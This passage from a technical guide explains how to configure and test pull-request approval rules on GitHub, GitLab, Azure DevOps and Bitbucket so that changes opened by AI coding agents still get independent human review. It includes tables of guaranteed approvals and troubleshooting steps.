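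If the website doesn't allow a reset together with "Require at least one approval on every iteration", the iteration option is better when the policy requires one approval. If the policy requires two, only one has to come after the last push, so the other could come from someone who never saw the final version.

Companies that manage settings as code should check which approval settings their tool supports. Pulumi's *azuredevops.BranchPolicyMinReviewers* (2025) lists the last-pusher option as `lastPusherCannotApprove`, but version 3.10.0 has no property for requiring approval on every iteration.

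### Bitbucket Cloud

In the Bitbucket repository's branch restrictions, the administrator selects `main` and blocks direct pushes. On the "Merge settings" tab, they set a minimum of one approval, turn on the option that removes approvals when the source branch changes, and select "Prevent a merge with unresolved merge checks". The last setting requires the Premium plan.

Bitbucket's API stores each restriction separately, with a `pattern` for the branch and a `kind` for the type of restriction. Atlassian's *Update/add the merge check* shows how to add the one that keeps approvals when the diff hasn't changed:

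```
POST /2.0/repositories/WORKSPACE/REPO/branch-restrictions

{ "pattern": "main", "kind": "smart_reset_pullrequest_approvals" }
```

This matches the company's revised policy and saves reviewers from approving the same diff twice. The API token needs the `admin:repository:bitbucket` scope. Atlassian's sample uses the branch name `master`, so copying it unchanged for a repository whose main branch is `main` will protect the wrong branch.

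Houwing's method should also work for the other restrictions. The administrator can set them once on the website, read them back through the same API and reuse their `kind` values in a script for the remaining repositories.

### How many independent approvals each setup guarantees

Let N be the number of required approvals. Let k be the largest number of counted approvals that can come from the requester or from people who added commits. The number of independent approvals that the platform guarantees is then:

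```
max(0, N − k)
```

Suppose Ana asks another company's bot to open a pull request on GitHub, and Ben adds a commit. GitHub probably counts approvals from both of them, so k is 2. If the branch requires two approvals, Ana and Ben can supply both, so the guarantee is zero.

The formula assumes that only people's approvals count. Each machine account whose approval can also count adds one to k, because a machine's approval isn't independent either. If an administrator lets Copilot approve pull requests, each GitHub figure in the table below falls by one, unless it is already zero.

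Each cell gives the guarantee for N = 1 and then for N = 2. "Defaults" means an administrator has required N approvals and changed nothing else. "Strictest" means every built-in option for excluding people is on, including approval on every iteration in Azure DevOps, and Bitbucket blocks merges that fail a check. The Case 2 results are for the least favourable order, in which the agent pushes after Ben.

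| Platform and agent | Case 1, defaults | Case 1, strictest | Case 2, defaults | Case 2, strictest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, Copilot or an app acting as Ana | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| GitHub, another app's own bot | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| GitLab, composite identity | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 0, 1 | 1, 2 |
| GitLab, ordinary service account | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Azure DevOps, agent signed in as Ana | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
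| Azure DevOps, agent with its own identity | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Bitbucket, Atlassian's coding agent | 0, 0 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Bitbucket, access token | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

With one required approval, only two setups meet the policy in both cases, and each does so only under certain conditions. They are GitLab with composite identity and Azure DevOps with an agent that uses Ana's login.

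On GitLab, the result for Case 2 holds only if Ben is still the committer of his own commit. If somebody else rebases the branch, k becomes 1 and the guarantee drops to 0 when N = 1 and to 1 when N = 2. GitLab's default figures also hold only if nobody edits the approval rule inside the merge request, although the default settings allow such edits.

The Azure DevOps figure for N = 1 is 1, although the formula gives 0 because Ben's vote counts towards the minimum and k is therefore 1. The iteration option separately requires somebody other than Ben to approve his push, and Ana's vote presumably can't meet that condition because she created the pull request. If the administrator uses the reset instead of the iteration option, the figures fall to 0 and 1. The setup also leaves the agent's work under Ana's name.

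Bitbucket's defaults guarantee nothing because the merge check only warns.

The table leaves out rules that require a named team because their effect depends on who is in the team. A company with a zero in its row can guarantee at least one independent approval on every platform by requiring one from a team whose members don't prompt agents or commit in that repository. GitHub's ruleset does this with the `required_reviewers` parameter, which takes the team's ID, a list of file patterns and a `minimum_approvals` value.

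### When a second required approval is enough

Raising N from 1 to 2 makes up for the missing committer rule only if k is 1, as it is in Case 2 when Copilot opens the pull request.

It stops working when a second person adds a commit. If Dan, another developer, corrects a test on the same branch, he and Ben can approve the change together without anyone else having to read it. Azure DevOps allows this even when it requires approval on every iteration.

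On a platform without a committer rule, the company can work out how many approvals it needs by adding up:

- the number of people, other than the requester, who may add commits
- one more if the requester's approval counts
- one for the independent approval

A change with two contributors needs three required approvals with Copilot and four with another company's bot. Few teams could work like that, and the number of contributors isn't known in advance, so a fixed number of required approvals can never fully replace a committer rule. With GitLab's committer rule and composite identity, one required approval is enough however many people add commits, as long as GitLab identifies all of them correctly.

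A second approval also takes a lot of reviewer time. In two weeks at the startup Bashi AI, 185 of the technical lead's pull requests needed a colleague's approval. Assuming ten minutes per review, a second approval on each would have added about 31 hours of work. The company's two other engineers would both have had to approve each one, and none could have merged while either was away.

A committer rule takes much less time because it requires extra work only when a reviewer has edited the branch. If that happened on one pull request in ten, somebody else would have had to review about 19 of the 185, which would take roughly three hours. A team on GitHub or Bitbucket can save a similar amount of time if reviewers ask the agent to make small fixes instead of pushing them. This avoids Ben's commit, but the platform can't enforce the practice. It is also only a partial solution because Ben has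 still told the agent what to write, and GitHub's rule about requesters may not cover him.

### Preparing a trial repository

The tests need the agent and four human accounts. Ana starts the agent, Ben adds commits, and Carla is the independent reviewer. All three should have permission to write and approve but no administrative rights. The fourth account belongs to an administrator, who changes the settings and takes no other part, because an administrator's account may be exempt from the rules being tested.

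The trial repository should have the same plan, visibility and inherited settings as the real one. The agent should connect the way the company plans to connect it in production, since the recorded author depends on the connection method.

Before testing approvals for a GitLab agent with composite identity, the administrator uses the agent's token to request a project that the service account can read but Ana can't. GitLab should refuse the request. If the request succeeds, GitLab isn't checking Ana's access, and the approval tests will give the results for an ordinary service account.

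The tests start with one required approval (N = 1), to show whether that approval unblocks the merge. With N = 2, it can be hard to tell whose approval the platform has counted. Each test needs a new pull request, because old approvals could affect the result. The tester should also try to merge, through the button or the API, instead of relying on the status shown on the page. On Bitbucket, a warning and a block can look much the same until someone tries to merge.

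### The tests and their expected results

The table shows the expected results for one common type of agent on each platform, with the settings described above and one required approval. "Blocked" means the platform refuses the merge.

| Test | GitHub, Copilot | GitLab, composite identity | Azure DevOps, agent's own identity | Bitbucket, access token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent opens the pull request and nobody approves | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
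| The agent opens it for Ana and Ana approves | Blocked | Blocked | Merges | Probably merges |
| Ben pushes a commit last and approves | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Merges |
| Ben pushes, the agent pushes again, Ben approves | Merges | Blocked | Blocked only with approval on every iteration | Merges |
| Only Carla approves, after the last push | Merges | Merges | Merges | Merges |
| Carla approves, then the agent changes another line | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
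| The agent's account tries to push straight to `main` | Refused | Refused | Refused | Refused |

A merge in the second, third or fourth row breaks the company's policy even when the table predicts it. The company has to close each of these gaps with a named team or a status check, or formally accept it.

If an agent uses Ana's login, every platform should block the merge in the second test. If the agent is another company's bot on GitHub or uses an ordinary service account on GitLab, Ana's approval will probably allow the merge.

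Another useful test uses N = 2 and has Ben push last, after which he and Carla both approve. GitLab should stop Ben from approving and Azure DevOps should ignore his vote, so both should block the merge. Bitbucket should allow it. GitHub probably will too, and its result will show whether GitHub counts the last pusher's approval when someone else has also approved.

### What an unexpected result suggests

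If a pull request merges with no approvals, either the rule isn't in force or the account that merged it is exempt. To find out which, the administrator can try to merge another unapproved pull request from a different, ordinary account. If only the first account can merge, the administrator should look for that account, and every group it belongs to, in the bypass list on GitHub, the bypass permissions on Azure DevOps or the exceptions in GitLab's policies.

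If every account can merge, the problem is in the rule itself. On GitHub, the ruleset may be disabled or in evaluate mode. On Azure DevOps, the policy may be optional. The command `az repos pr policy list --id`, followed by the pull request's number, lists the policies that apply to it, according to Microsoft's *az repos pr policy*. On Bitbucket, the workspace may lack Premium, or the option that prevents the merge may be off.

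When Ana's approval unexpectedly allows a merge, the administrator should first check the recorded author. If GitLab lists a service account as the author, composite identity isn't working. On GitHub, the administrator should confirm that @copilot opened the pull request at Ana's request, since GitHub's rule is written for someone who asks Copilot to create one, and that Copilot's code reviewer hasn't supplied the missing approval. On Azure DevOps, an agent that uses Ana's login should make her the creator, so a counted vote suggests that someone has allowed requestors to approve their own changes.

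If GitLab lets Ben approve after he has pushed a commit, the likeliest cause is the wrong committer email. This command shows the author and committer of each commit on the branch:

```
git log --format=fuller main..BRANCH
```

If the commit shows Ben's name with an address that isn't on his GitLab account, he should correct his Git settings and repeat the test with a new commit. If the committer field of Ben's commit shows Ana's name or the service account's, somebody has probably rebased the branch. If the names and addresses are all correct, the committer setting is probably turned off, or a script has set the API field to the opposite of the intended value.

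Carla's approval can fail for harmless reasons. She may lack the permission level or team membership the rule requires. On GitLab, if a script submits an approval immediately after a push, the approval can disappear because GitLab hasn't finished processing the commits. Waiting a minute and approving again will show whether that was the problem.

If Carla's approval remains after the agent's later push, the administrator should check that the push changed the diff. An empty commit or a clean rebase is a poor test because three of the four platforms can keep the approval in that case. If the diff did change, the setting that cancels approvals is off or applies to a different branch.

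A successful direct push to `main` is the most serious result, because no approval rule applies to it. On GitLab and Bitbucket, the administrator should first check who may push to the branch. On GitHub and Azure DevOps, requiring a pull request already blocks direct pushes, so an exemption is the more likely cause.

The company should repeat the tests whenever it connects a new agent, changes how an existing one signs in, or upgrades a self-hosted server. An auditor will want the dated results, the settings in force at the time, and the names of the accounts used.
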